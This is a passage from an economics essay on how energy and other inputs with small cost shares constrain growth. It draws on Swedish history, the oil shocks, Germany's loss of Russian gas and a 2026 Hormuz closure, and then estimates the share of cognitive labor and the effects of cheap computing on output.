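If σ is below 1 and effective energy, A_E E, stays fixed, output eventually stops growing no matter how much A_L improves. If effective energy is very abundant, the energy term almost vanishes and the economy behaves as in Solow's model. The same equations can therefore describe a preindustrial economy short of energy and a modern one in which economists can nearly ignore energy.

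Stern and Kander applied the model to Sweden from 1800 to 2000. They counted food and fodder as energy, along with firewood, coal, oil and electricity. By that definition, the value of energy fell from around 90 percent of GDP in 1800 to just over 10 percent in 2000. As a share of gross output, which is GDP plus the value of energy, it fell from about half to about a tenth.

If σ is below 1, energy's share should fall as energy becomes more plentiful. Stern and Kander's four sets of estimates for σ range from 0.64 to 0.69. According to Stern's review, a survey of many earlier studies also found an elasticity below 1 between capital and energy. Stern and Kander used a σ of 0.675 in their simulation. At that value, with no growth in effective energy, unlimited capital and labor could have raised Swedish gross output only about fourfold from its 1800 level. From the 2000 level, the same equation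 allows an increase of about 145-fold. That figure lies far outside the data and is very sensitive to σ, falling to 11-fold if σ is 0.5.

Alternatively, energy's share may have fallen because Sweden moved from activities that used a lot of energy to ones that used little, with σ equal to 1 in each. Against this, Stern and Kander point out that no Swedish industry today spends as large a share on energy as the whole economy did in 1800, but they concede that this explanation is hard to refute.

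They then simulated what would have happened if one factor had stayed at its 1800 level. The table, calculated from their simulated incomes, shows how much growth in GDP per person Sweden would have lost, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Simulated growth | Amount of energy | Quality of fuels | Energy technology | Labor technology | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
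| 1850–1900 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1900–50 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1950–2000 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The losses don't add up to total growth, because each factor's effect depends on the others. In the nineteenth century nearly all growth came from energy, mostly from better ways of using it. After 1950, technology that makes labor more productive mattered more than any single energy factor, and Stern and Kander call it the dominant source of growth. But if the amount of energy, its quality and its technology had all stayed at their 1800 levels, growth after 1950 would have been about 3.0 percentage points a year lower, compared with 1.8 points without better labor technology. In that case, income per person in 2000 would have been about 1 percent of its actual level and lower than in 1800. Stern and Kander stress that this isn't a realistic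 history, since people would have saved, invented and had children differently. In the published version, which has the same title, Stern and Kander (2012) again call labor technology the main source of growth after 1950 but add that energy still plays a role.

The nineteenth-century results are less secure than the later ones. There were no capital data before 1850, so Stern and Kander assumed that labor technology didn't improve in 1800–50 and chose the growth rate of energy technology that made the model match GDP in 1800. The growth of energy technology in that period is therefore a residual. For 1850–1900 they estimated that labor technology got worse by 0.6 percent a year. They found this hard to believe, though other studies had also found falling productivity in Swedish industry. If labor technology was actually improving, the model overstates the contribution of energy technology.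 A lower σ removes the decline, so they suspected that their estimates of σ were somewhat high.

"Energy technology" is also a very broad term here. It covers more efficient stoves and any new product that uses energy more productively. Stern and Kander give the computer as an example. Some of what the table lists under energy is therefore better information processing.

### Old fuels and new ones

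Kander and Stern looked more closely at 1850–1950 and separated traditional energy, such as firewood and animal power, from modern fuels and hydroelectricity. Their working paper, *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden*, attributes more than a third of growth in that century to energy and the technology for using it.

The one-third figure came from growth accounting. The published version, Kander and Stern (2014), used a counterfactual simulation instead, and its abstract no longer gives the figure. Unlike growth accounting, a simulation that removes the energy also removes the capital it would have led to, so one third isn't an estimate of how much growth Sweden would have lost without the energy.

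The order of events is the same in both versions. Until 1890, better use of traditional energy contributed more to growth than better use of modern energy, even though modern energy technology improved faster. Suppose traditional energy makes up 40 percent of costs and its use improves 1 percent a year, while modern energy makes up 5 percent and its use improves 3 percent. The improvements in traditional energy then add 0.40 percentage points to growth, and those in modern energy add 0.15. Modern energy became far more important after 1890, but technology that makes labor more productive gradually overtook it as the largest source of growth.

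### Energy per worker worldwide

Sweden is a small country that adopted much of its technology from abroad. Semieniuk studied economies that produce more than 95 percent of world output, using data for 1950–2012 and leaving out residential energy where he could. In the 1950s, the 1970s and 2000–12, a country whose output per worker grew 1 percentage point faster typically increased its fossil energy per worker about 1 point faster. The corresponding increase was 1.4 points in the 1960s, but 0.4 in 1981–90 and 0.6 in 1990–2000, after the oil shocks and during the collapse of the planned economies.

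Some rich regions have departed from this pattern. Between 1971 and 2012, output per worker in North America rose 1.4 percent a year while fossil energy per worker fell 1.0 percent a year. Factories moving abroad may explain part of this divergence. In East Asia, output per worker rose 6.6 percent a year and fossil energy per worker rose 4.3 percent.

Semieniuk says his data can't show whether energy raised productivity or productivity raised energy use. Better technology could increase energy use just as it increases investment, since firms that build more factories buy more fuel to run them. The worldwide pattern is good evidence that fast growth has usually needed much more energy, but it would look the same whether energy's weight were 0.05 or 0.5.

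### What can move from the residual to energy

Growth in energy use can fairly be counted as input growth rather than TFP, because fuel is an input like any other. This changes TFP growth little in a modern economy. If energy makes up 5 percent of costs and its use grows 2 percent a year, it explains 0.1 percentage points of annual growth. Kümmel and Lindenberger's estimate of 0.35 for the output elasticity of energy in the United States would raise that to 0.7 points, but the evidence for such a high weight is weak. The reduction in TFP growth should be much larger for an economy like nineteenth-century Sweden's, where energy accounted for a large share of costs.

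The gain from switching to a better fuel can be credited only partly to energy. Statisticians could count a switch from firewood to electricity as more energy input, just as they count a switch to better-educated workers as more labor. But much of electricity's higher value comes from power stations and grids, which the accounts already include as capital, and from the ideas behind them.

Improvements in efficiency should stay in the residual, or be counted as capital where firms paid for them by buying better machines. Ayres and Warr's residual disappeared because they counted these improvements as part of the energy input. In Stern and Kander's figures for 1800–2000, the amount of energy grew 1.3 percent a year, its quality 0.5 percent and energy technology 1.8 percent. About half of the growth in effective energy therefore came from technology, and only a little over a third came from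 using more fuel.

Even if we call these gains ideas, ideas alone may not have been able to produce them. Stern argues that theories which explain growth by energy and ignore knowledge are incomplete, but also that the value of knowledge depends on how much energy and other inputs people can combine with it. In Stern and Kander's simulation, Swedes with all the technology of 2000 but only the energy supply of 1800 would have had 42 percent of their actual income.

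## Can an input with a small cost share hold back the whole economy?

Energy makes up only about 5 percent of a modern economy's costs, but the economy would stop within days without any. The cost share measures what slightly more or less energy is worth, so it can't be used to estimate the damage from losing all of it.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, for small changes, a producer becoming 1 percent more efficient raises total output by 1 percent times that producer's sales as a fraction of GDP. For an input such as labor, the fraction is its cost share, so 1 percent more of an input with a 5 percent share raises output by 0.05 percent. The weights in growth accounting follow the same reasoning, but Hulten's theorem covers a whole economy, however complicated its supply chains are. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) points out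 that this is surprising, since one would expect the effect to depend on how easily buyers can find a substitute.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with the electricity industry. Each has sales of about 4 percent of American GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that equal setbacks to the two should do equal damage. That is true of a tiny setback, but hardly anyone would expect it of a large one.

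A large loss is a series of small ones, and the share changes along the way. If the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, a 1 percent shortage raises the price by more than 1 percent. Buyers then spend more on the input in total, its share goes up, and the next 1 percent lost does more harm. When the input becomes more plentiful, its share falls and each addition is worth less. Only at σ = 1 does the original share give the right answer for a change of any size. Baqaee and Farhi show that averaging the shares before and after the change gives a better approximation:

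$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{before}} + s_{\text{after}})\;\Delta \ln X$$

Here Y is output, X is the amount of the input and s is its share.

They also simulated the American economy industry by industry. A severe setback to oil and gas did far more damage than one to retail trade, although the two industries have similar sales. Almost every industry uses oil, and oil producers buy relatively little from other industries, so moving resources into oil does little to restore production. Losing a single firm usually does less damage than you would expect from its sales, because customers can switch to its competitors.

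### Halving an input, or making it unlimited

Take the CES function from earlier, with an input X that makes up 5 percent of costs and σ = 0.3. Z is everything else, and both start at 1:

$$Y = \left[0.05\,X^{-7/3} + 0.95\,Z^{-7/3}\right]^{-3/7}$$

If X falls by half, its term grows from 0.05 to 0.05 × 2^(7/3) = 0.252. The bracket becomes 1.202, and output is 1.202^(−3/7) = 0.924, a loss of 7.6 percent. If X becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero and output is 0.95^(−3/7) = 1.022, a gain of 2.2 percent.

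| Amount of X | Change in output | Cost share of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | −65% | 92% |
| A quarter | −29% | 57% |
| Half | −7.6% | 21% |
| Double | +1.8% | 1% |
| Unlimited | +2.2% | 0% |

Halving the input reduces output by more than three times as much as an unlimited supply would raise it. Doubling the input achieves four fifths of the possible gain. If the input's share stayed at its original 5 percent, halving it would reduce output by only 3.4 percent. Using 13 percent, the average of its shares before and after the halving, gives a loss of 8.6 percent, which is much closer to the true figure.

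With the same numbers, a fixed X limits how much growth in the other inputs can raise output. If all other inputs double while X stays the same, X halves relative to the rest, and output rises 85 percent instead of 100. If they grow tenfold, output grows only 3.5-fold, and however much they grow, it can never exceed 3.6 times its original level. An input that starts at 5 percent of costs can therefore limit the whole economy, but its share is no longer small by the time it does.

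### The oil shocks of the 1970s

The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974, after OPEC restricted supply, and to a peak of $37 in 1980, after revolution and war disrupted production in Iran. World spending on crude rose from 1.8 percent of GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13 percent below trend between 1973 and 1980. If oil's share of GDP had stayed at its 1972 level, that shortfall would have reduced world output by 0.018 × 13, or 0.23 percent. Because the share rose, the reduction was 0.61 percent, using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7 percent.

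The loss was therefore 2.6 times what the original share implied, and this ratio doesn't depend on the estimate of 13 percent. The size of the loss is much less certain. A 2017 draft of the same paper, which described the shock in terms of prices, put the loss at 2.4 percent.

In the CES function, a share that quadruples when supply is 13 percent short implies a σ of about 0.08. This estimate is probably too low, because people were also paying for protection against shortages that had not yet happened. Kilian, Plante and Richter (2026) report in *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means* that the 1973 war removed little more than 6 percent of the world's oil supply, and that the 1979 price rise was due more to fear of a major disruption than to an actual one.

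The recessions were deeper than these estimates suggest. American GDP fell 2.5 percent after the first shock, and West German GDP fell 0.9 percent in 1975. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) discuss several possible reasons in *The Power of Substitution*. For example, households facing high fuel prices bought fewer cars, so carworkers lost their jobs and spending fell further. Central banks also raised interest rates around the time of several of the oil shocks. The fall in GDP is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to produce things with less oil.

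### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia. In March, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors estimated that losing this gas would lower output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy Germany's prosperity, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

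Most of the disagreement was about σ. Gas accounted for about 1 percent of German spending. If σ were exactly zero, 20 percent less gas would mean 20 percent less output. At σ = 0.05 the loss would be 2.7 percent, and at σ = 1 it would be 0.2 percent, so even very limited substitution prevents most of the loss. Managers who said their plants could not run without gas may have been right about those plants. But buyers can also get a product from a different plant or use a different product, so σ is usually higher for a country than for a factory.

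Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany sharply in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. The lost gas equaled 41 percent of Germany's earlier consumption. Germany replaced much of it with gas from Norway and other countries, and used 20 percent less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. Moll and colleagues attribute only about 13 percent of the savings in 2022 to mild weather.

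German GDP grew 1.9 percent in 2022, but fell 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. This is strong evidence against the forecasts of a 12 percent loss, which could be right only if GDP would have grown by about that much without the cutoff of Russian gas. We can't tell from these figures whether the true loss was nearer 1 percent or 3, because nobody knows exactly how much Germany would have grown with the gas.

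Production fell by close to 20 percent in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass, but only slightly in the rest of industry. The feared chain of shortages, from glass to medicine bottles to medicine, didn't happen. BASF, for instance, made less ammonia in Germany but supplied its customers from its American plants and other sources.

Gas's share of national spending rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent. Together with the one-fifth drop in gas use, that implies a σ of roughly 0.14 and a production loss of about 0.5 percent. This calculation is rough, since 4 percent was a peak. It also leaves out the extra money Germany paid foreign suppliers, which lowered incomes even where production didn't fall.

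Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that events had confirmed the forecast but stressed that the forecast assumed good policy. Germany gave households a payment based on their past gas use and left them to pay the full market price for each additional unit, so they could afford their bills but still had a reason to turn down the heating. A price cap would have weakened that reason.

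A more serious limitation is that Germany could buy gas and ammonia from the rest of the world. If the whole world were short of gas, there would be nowhere else to buy it.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The oil shock of 2026 is closer to that case. War with Iran closed the strait through which most Persian Gulf oil reaches the market, and Kilian and colleagues estimated that a complete stop to exports would remove close to 20 percent of world supply. In their model, global output is about 0.7 percent lower in the first quarter of such a closure. Multiplying the lost supply by oil's usual share of about 2 percent of GDP gives a loss of only 0.4 percent. But halving the modeled shortage removes a little less than half of the loss, so the damage doesn't accelerate as the shortage grows, unlike in the CES example.

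Global Issues' *The Oil Market Absorbed the War Shock, but Buffers Are Running Low* (2026) reports that lower oil consumption, especially in Asia, did the most to close the gap between supply and demand from March to May. Producers outside the Gulf also raised output by nearly 2 million barrels a day. In October the International Monetary Fund still expected the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026, compared with 3.5 percent in 2025, even though oil had stayed above $100 a barrel. But Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that the Fund credited strong AI investment with offsetting the energy shock, so the small slowdown understates how much the oil shortage hurt growth.

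### Why substitution takes time

σ rises with the time people have to adjust. A factory can't convert a gas-fired glass furnace to oil overnight, but it may be able to within a year. Over a decade it can replace the furnace with one that needs less fuel, and over several decades engineers can invent better furnaces.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, separate these effects using American data on fossil fuels. From year to year, fuel's share of income rises and falls almost in step with its price, because people keep using nearly the same amount. This implies a σ of only about 0.02. Given that value, they can work out how productively the economy used its fuel:

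$$A_E = \frac{Y}{E}\; s_E^{\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

E is the amount of fuel, s_E is its share of income, and A_E is the level of energy-saving technology. Between 1949 and 1973, A_E hardly changed, and fuel per worker grew along with output per worker. When fuel prices rose in the 1970s, A_E began to grow quickly. Since then, fuel per worker has fallen while output per worker has continued to rise.

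One explanation is that a limited number of researchers can work either on saving fuel or on making capital and labor more productive. When fuel is expensive, research on saving it becomes more profitable. As fuel-saving technology improves, the economy needs less fuel for the same output, and fuel's share of income falls back. Over decades the share is fairly stable, as it would be with σ = 1, although firms can substitute almost nothing for fuel in any given year. But research on saving fuel takes researchers away from other work, and in the data, other technology tended to improve more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster.

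The evidence for new technology is less direct than it looks. At σ = 0.02 the exponent in the formula is about −0.02, so even a fourfold rise in fuel's share changes A_E by only 3 percent. A_E is therefore almost equal to output per unit of fuel, and it counts importing more steel or spending more on haircuts as energy-saving technology. Imports can't explain the worldwide trend, though. The IMF's *Energy efficiency and fuel diversification help cushion the oil shock* (2026) reports that the world now uses about half as much energy per dollar of output as in 1980. Some of that decline may still come from the shift toward services.

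The next table shows how much the result for the input that makes up 5 percent of costs depends on σ. The low values are typical of short-run estimates, while 0.7 is close to Stern and Kander's estimate for energy in Sweden over two centuries.

| σ | Output if the input is halved | Output if the input is unlimited | Output if everything else is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −31% | +0.6% | 1.4 times |
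| 0.3 | −7.6% | +2.2% | 3.6 times |
| 0.7 | −3.9% | +13% | about 1,100 times |
| 1 | −3.4% | no limit | no limit |

As σ rises, scarcity lowers output less and abundance raises it more. At σ = 0.7, halving the input still lowers output more than doubling the input raises it, but an unlimited supply now raises output over three times as much as halving lowers it. So the rule that scarcity lowers output far more than abundance raises it applies mainly in the short run, or to inputs that remain hard to replace.

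### What carries over to thinking

Suppose cognitive labor receives 40 percent of income. Increasing it by 1 percent from today's level would add about 0.4 percent to output, whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ. The gain from a hundredfold increase does depend on σ, so we can't infer it from the income share alone. At the same σ, though, a 40 percent share allows a larger gain than a 5 percent share would.

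When an industry's output becomes plentiful and spending shifts elsewhere, further productivity gains in that industry add less to the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US total factor productivity would have risen 87 percent between 1948 and 2014 if every industry had kept its 1948 weight in the economy. It rose 68 percent because spending moved toward industries whose productivity grew slowly. Some of that shift happened because people wanted different things as they grew richer, but complementarity has the same effect. If machine cognition made thinking cheap, spending could move in the same way toward energy, machines and physical work.

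An input's cost share today is also a poor guide to its role in past growth. Energy's share of Swedish output fell steeply as its supply grew, so judging by the share in 2000 would miss most of what energy did. Similarly, companies spend almost nothing on each calculation because computers made arithmetic cheap, yet a bank couldn't open without those calculations. Thinking may have a large share today because it drove past growth, or because it stayed scarce while coal, steam and machinery became plentiful.

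The oil and gas estimates of σ measure how easily people replace fuel, so they can't simply be applied to thinking. No country has suddenly lost a fifth of its thinking or seen it grow a hundredfold. But the method used for oil would also work for thinking. If machine cognition expands and the share of income going to human and machine thinking combined falls sharply, thinking and the other inputs are complements, and further expansion will add less and less to output. If that share rises, they are substitutes, and the original share will have understated the gain.

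## How much of today's work, and of yesterday's, is cognitive?

Cognitive labor receives between 20 and 45 percent of American GDP, depending on which work we count as cognitive. Statistical agencies record pay by occupation, not by how much thinking a job takes, so economists have to sort jobs or tasks themselves. They disagree mostly about work that takes both thought and physical presence, such as nursing, teaching and selling.

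### Work that people can do at home

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used surveys of American workers in nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled out working from home for an occupation if, for example, its workers spend most of their time walking, or if handling objects, operating vehicles or serving the public is very important to the job. The remaining occupations account for 37 percent of jobs and 46 percent of wages.

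Dingel and Neiman call the 37 percent an upper bound, since they excluded only jobs that people clearly can't do at home. That figure includes 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers, which made sense during the school closures of 2020. Leaving teachers out would lower it by about six points. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day.

But this upper bound counts only whole jobs. It leaves out a nurse's record-keeping, for example, because she has to be on the ward for her patients. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI classified individual tasks instead. He had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, the US government database that Dingel and Neiman also used, and it labeled about 34 percent as tasks that can be done remotely.

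All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13 percent of occupations. If remote tasks were scattered at random, this would be true of fewer than one occupation in 200, so they cluster in certain jobs. Even so, if those 13 percent of occupations are entirely remote and hold 13 percent of all tasks, about three fifths of remote tasks belong to jobs that also need someone on site. An employer who automated these tasks would still need a person for the rest of the job. The 34 percent is also only a rough guide to the share of work, because a list of tasks doesn't show how many hours each one takes or what it pays.

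Results for other countries depend just as much on the method. *Working from home for good?* uses employers' reports to estimate that about 25 percent of German workers could work from home, and cites earlier estimates of 29, 37 and 56 percent. Employers may have left out people who could do only a few of their tasks at home. Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021), in *Who and how many can work from home?*, asked online workers to judge official job descriptions and got 38 percent for Norway.

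### Thinking that needs a body

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition. Korinek and colleagues count 12 of the 22 major occupational groups in American statistics as cognitive, covering management, professional, sales and office work. These groups included 62.4 percent of workers in 2025. They assume that AI will eventually be able to affect all of this work, but estimate that it affected only about 14 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026.

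Many of these jobs need a person to be physically present. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, therefore distinguish whether work takes thought from whether people can do it "in a disembodied way". They put surgeons, courtroom lawyers and classroom teachers in the physical sector, even though all of them think hard for a living. For teaching, they cite research showing that American school districts that taught online during the pandemic had significantly worse results.

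| Job | Possible at home (Dingel and Neiman) | Cognitive occupation (Korinek and colleagues) | Disembodied (Kording and Marinescu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classroom teacher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surgeon | No | Yes | No |
| Cashier | No | Yes | No |
| Electrician | No | No | No |

Kording and Marinescu set the physical share of the workforce at about 30 percent, the proportion of workers who have to use their feet or legs. They don't directly measure the share of work that can be done without a body. Manual occupations make up 44 percent of jobs but receive about 30 percent of earnings. Surgeons and teachers aren't in manual occupations, so the earnings figure leaves out much of the work that Kording and Marinescu call physical. The other 70 percent of earnings is better read as the share paid for all cognitive work, including work that also needs a body.

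### From pay to GDP

To turn a share of wages into a share of GDP, we multiply it by labor's share of income. With Dingel and Neiman's 46 percent and a labor share of 0.6, that gives

$$0.46 \times 0.6 = 0.276$$

or about 28 percent of GDP. With a labor share of two thirds it would be 31 percent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use one third in an example about automating all cognitive tasks. They get it by assuming that half of labor's two thirds pays for cognitive work, so it is a round number and not a measurement.

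| Definition | Share of jobs | Share of pay | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tasks (Barnett) | 34% of tasks | 34%, if pay follows tasks | 20% |
| Jobs possible at home (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | 46% | 28% |
| Half of labor income (Jones and Tonetti) | – | 50%, assumed | 33% |
| Cognitive occupations (Korinek and colleagues) | 62% | 62%, assumed | 37% |
| Nonmanual jobs (Kording and Marinescu) | 56% | 70% | 42% |

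The GDP column uses a labor share of 0.6, except for Jones and Tonetti's figure. Korinek and colleagues use the same percentage for cognitive occupations' share of jobs and of pay, because all workers in their model initially earn the same wage. That percentage is probably too low for pay, since the average nonmanual job pays about 1.8 times as much as the average manual one in Kording and Marinescu's figures. If the same ratio held for Korinek and colleagues' groups, cognitive occupations would receive about 75 percent of pay, or 45 percent of GDP.

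The 20 to 28 percent range from the remote-work measures is the most relevant one for work that a computer could do without a robot. None of these figures includes cognitive work that machines already do, because the income from it goes to the owners of capital.

### Running the economy and changing it

Little of this cognitive work is research. Korinek and colleagues put research spending at 3.5 percent of American GDP in 2024, and some of that pays for equipment and materials. Even if all of it were wages, research would be only about an eighth of cognitive labor by Dingel and Neiman's definition and less than a tenth by Korinek and colleagues' own.

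Most other cognitive workers keep the economy running. They process payrolls, answer customers, schedule deliveries and check contracts, and somebody has to do much the same work again next month. A better way of processing payrolls stays useful for years and can spread to other firms. Cheaper routine cognitive work would therefore mainly raise the level of output, while cheaper research could keep output growing.

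### From the farm to the office

The share of American workers in white-collar jobs rose from about one in five in 1910 to three in five in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000*.

| Percent of employment | 1910 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical workers | 4.4 | 23.3 |
| Managers, officials and proprietors | 6.5 | 14.2 |
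| Clerical workers | 5.2 | 17.4 |
| Sales workers | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| *All white-collar workers* | *20.5* | *61.7* |
| Farmers and farm laborers | 33.0 | 1.2 |
| Craftsmen, operatives and other laborers | 37.0 | 23.9 |
| Service workers, including household servants | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The occupations that Korinek and colleagues classify as cognitive are roughly the same jobs as those in the white-collar rows, and they made up 62.4 percent of employment in 2025. The comparison is loose because the official categories have changed, but it suggests that the white-collar share of employment tripled in 90 years and then barely changed in the next 25.

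White-collar work is an imperfect measure of thinking. Even in its early use, the term covered at least three very different types of worker, according to the encyclopedia entry *Employment, White Collar*. A clerk who copied letters all day in 1910 may have exercised less judgment than a farmer who decided what to plant, repaired his own tools and bargained over prices. As large companies replaced farms and workshops, planning and bookkeeping became separate jobs. Some of the rise in cognitive employment therefore comes from moving existing mental work into offices.

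Occupation counts can also hide growth in cognitive work. Equitable Growth's *New data on the changing U.S. occupational structure* describes research by the economist Enghin Atalay and colleagues, who found that most of the shift from routine to nonroutine tasks since the 1960s happened within occupations. Nursing, for example, required little or no training in the early twentieth century and now requires medical training, but the job title is the same, so the change doesn't appear in the table.

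Differences between countries today resemble the changes over time in the United States. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do over 40 percent of jobs at home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but less than 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey. They assumed that each occupation involves the same tasks in every country as it does in the United States, which is doubtful for poorer countries.

### Routine and nonroutine tasks

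In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a different division, between routine and nonroutine tasks. A task is routine if people can do it by following explicit rules that a programmer can write down. Routine tasks include cognitive work such as bookkeeping and manual work such as repetitive assembly. Legal argument is a nonroutine cognitive task, and cleaning a cluttered room is a nonroutine manual one. They argued that computers replace people in both kinds of routine task and make people more productive at nonroutine problem-solving. The division is less useful for today's AI, because language models learn from examples and can draft a legal argument even though nobody wrote down the rules.

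Kording and Marinescu cite later figures in which routine jobs fell from 49 percent of cognitive jobs in 1976–89 to about 35 percent in 2018. They use the 14-point drop as a rough estimate of how much cognitive work computers had automated. But the share could have fallen without any routine job disappearing. For example, adding 40 nonroutine jobs to an economy with 49 routine and 51 nonroutine cognitive jobs would also lower the routine share to 35 percent.

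In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) covered a much longer period. They had a language model describe the tasks of American occupations in each decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely the text of new patents resembled each task. Before 1980, new technology was mostly related to manual work. Throughout the period, occupations whose manual tasks resembled new patents tended to lose jobs. Occupations whose cognitive tasks resembled new patents tended to gain jobs before the computer era but lose them after the 1960s, apparently because earlier inventions helped people with cognitive tasks, whereas software increasingly did some of those tasks itself.

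The descriptions of nineteenth-century work are only as good as the language model's sources, and many inventions were never patented. The labor market may also influence patenting, since inventors have more reason to replace workers who are scarce. Liu and colleagues addressed this by predicting patents from earlier breakthroughs in related fields.

### What a rising pay share says about complements

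The move into offices is also evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution. Let C be the output of cognitive tasks, P the output of physical tasks, and s_C and s_P their shares of income. Dividing Jones and Tonetti's formula for one share by the same formula for the other gives

$$\frac{s_C}{s_P} = a\left(\frac{C}{P}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where a is a constant. As with oil, a σ below 1 means that the scarcer kind gains share. Suppose cognitive tasks start with 25 percent of income, and physical output then grows tenfold while cognitive output grows threefold. The cognitive share rises to 53 percent if σ is 0.5 and falls to 15 percent if σ is 2.

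Engines, electric motors and farm machinery greatly increased how much each worker could lift, carry and harvest in the twentieth century. Until computers spread, people did most of the thinking. If physical output did grow faster than cognitive output, a rising share of cognitive work suggests that physical and cognitive work are complements.

The employment figures show that white-collar workers' share of all pay almost certainly rose between 1910 and 2000. If they earned 1.8 times as much as other workers in 2000, they received about 75 percent of all pay. To receive that share in 1910, they would have had to earn more than 11 times as much as other workers.

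The weak point in this inference is that nobody can measure the output of thinking. Schooling, telephones and computers all increased it, and if it grew faster than physical output, the same rise in pay would imply a σ above 1. Barnett cites a review of 682 estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled labor. Most were between 1 and 3, and the review suggested a true value near 4 after allowing for journals' preference for certain results. But those estimates measure how easily employers can replace one group of workers with another, not how easily thinking can replace physical work. A graduate can replace a shelf stacker because the graduate can also stack shelves, which extra planning can't do by itself.

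The cognitive share could also have risen for reasons unrelated to σ. People spend more on education and health care as they get richer, and some factories moved abroad while their head offices stayed.

The evidence from individual industries is also mixed. Barnett points out that farming shrank to 1 or 2 percent of American GDP as machines made it more productive, but that textiles grew in importance when Britain mechanized them. British mills could sell their cheaper cloth abroad, so they could expand much further than British demand would have allowed. The world economy as a whole has no outside customers, so farming is probably the better guide to it.

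Liu and colleagues found further evidence that tasks within an occupation are complements. When new technology resembled all of an occupation's tasks, employment tended to fall. When the same average exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, employment held up better, because workers could spend more time on the others. Their model predicts that AI will partly reverse the twentieth-century pattern and shift relative demand toward jobs that require less education and pay less. That prediction assumes AI will replace people in cognitive tasks as machinery once did in manual ones, at least where the tasks don't require much experience.

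## How much past growth came from machines taking over human tasks?

Computing is the best historical test of what happens when one kind of thinking becomes almost free, because machines took over arithmetic long before AI could do work like drafting contracts. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure the effect of automating both physical and mental tasks. They estimate that American total factor productivity would have grown at least 87 percent less since 1950 if machines had taken over no further tasks. The cost of computing is well documented, but the 87 percent figure depends on a language model's guesses about how people used to work.

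### The price of arithmetic

Until about 1900, clerks did nearly all calculation by hand. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) estimates that manufacturers had built about 690 calculating machines by 1880 and 910,000 by 1920. It cites a 1909 test by Burroughs in which a clerk added figures six times as fast with the company's adding machine as without it.

Nordhaus measures computing power by how fast a device performs standard calculations, and sets the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1. That person can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. By his estimate, performance has since risen by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier version, also accounts for cost and finds that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought 1 trillion to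 5 trillion times as much computing as in 1900, an increase of 30 to 35 percent a year. Efficiency had risen only about tenfold in the century before the Second World War. According to Nordhaus's 2001 draft, computing power grew 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001.

These figures are rough. The standard task changed from adding columns of numbers to running complex programs, and Nordhaus left out the cost and benefits of software and internet connections. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* warns that his data appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, for reasons AI Impacts hasn't investigated. But even if the gain was a billionfold rather than a trillionfold, each dollar still bought an average of 23 percent more computing performance every year for a century.

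The cost of computing has kept falling quickly since then, though more slowly from the mid-2010s (Coyle and Hampton, 2023, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*). The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster, by about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries.

### What computing added to growth

Economists measure computing's contribution to growth much as Crafts measured steam's. The production effect is the gain from making computers more efficiently, and the use effect is the gain from using more computers per hour worked.

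If computers earn 4 percent of business income and computing capital per hour grows 20 percent a year, the use effect is 0.8 percentage points a year, about as much as all TFP growth in 2025. If the share falls to 3 percent and growth to 10 percent, the effect is only 0.3 points. A cheap input can therefore add a lot to growth while its quantity is rising quickly, but much less once that rise slows.

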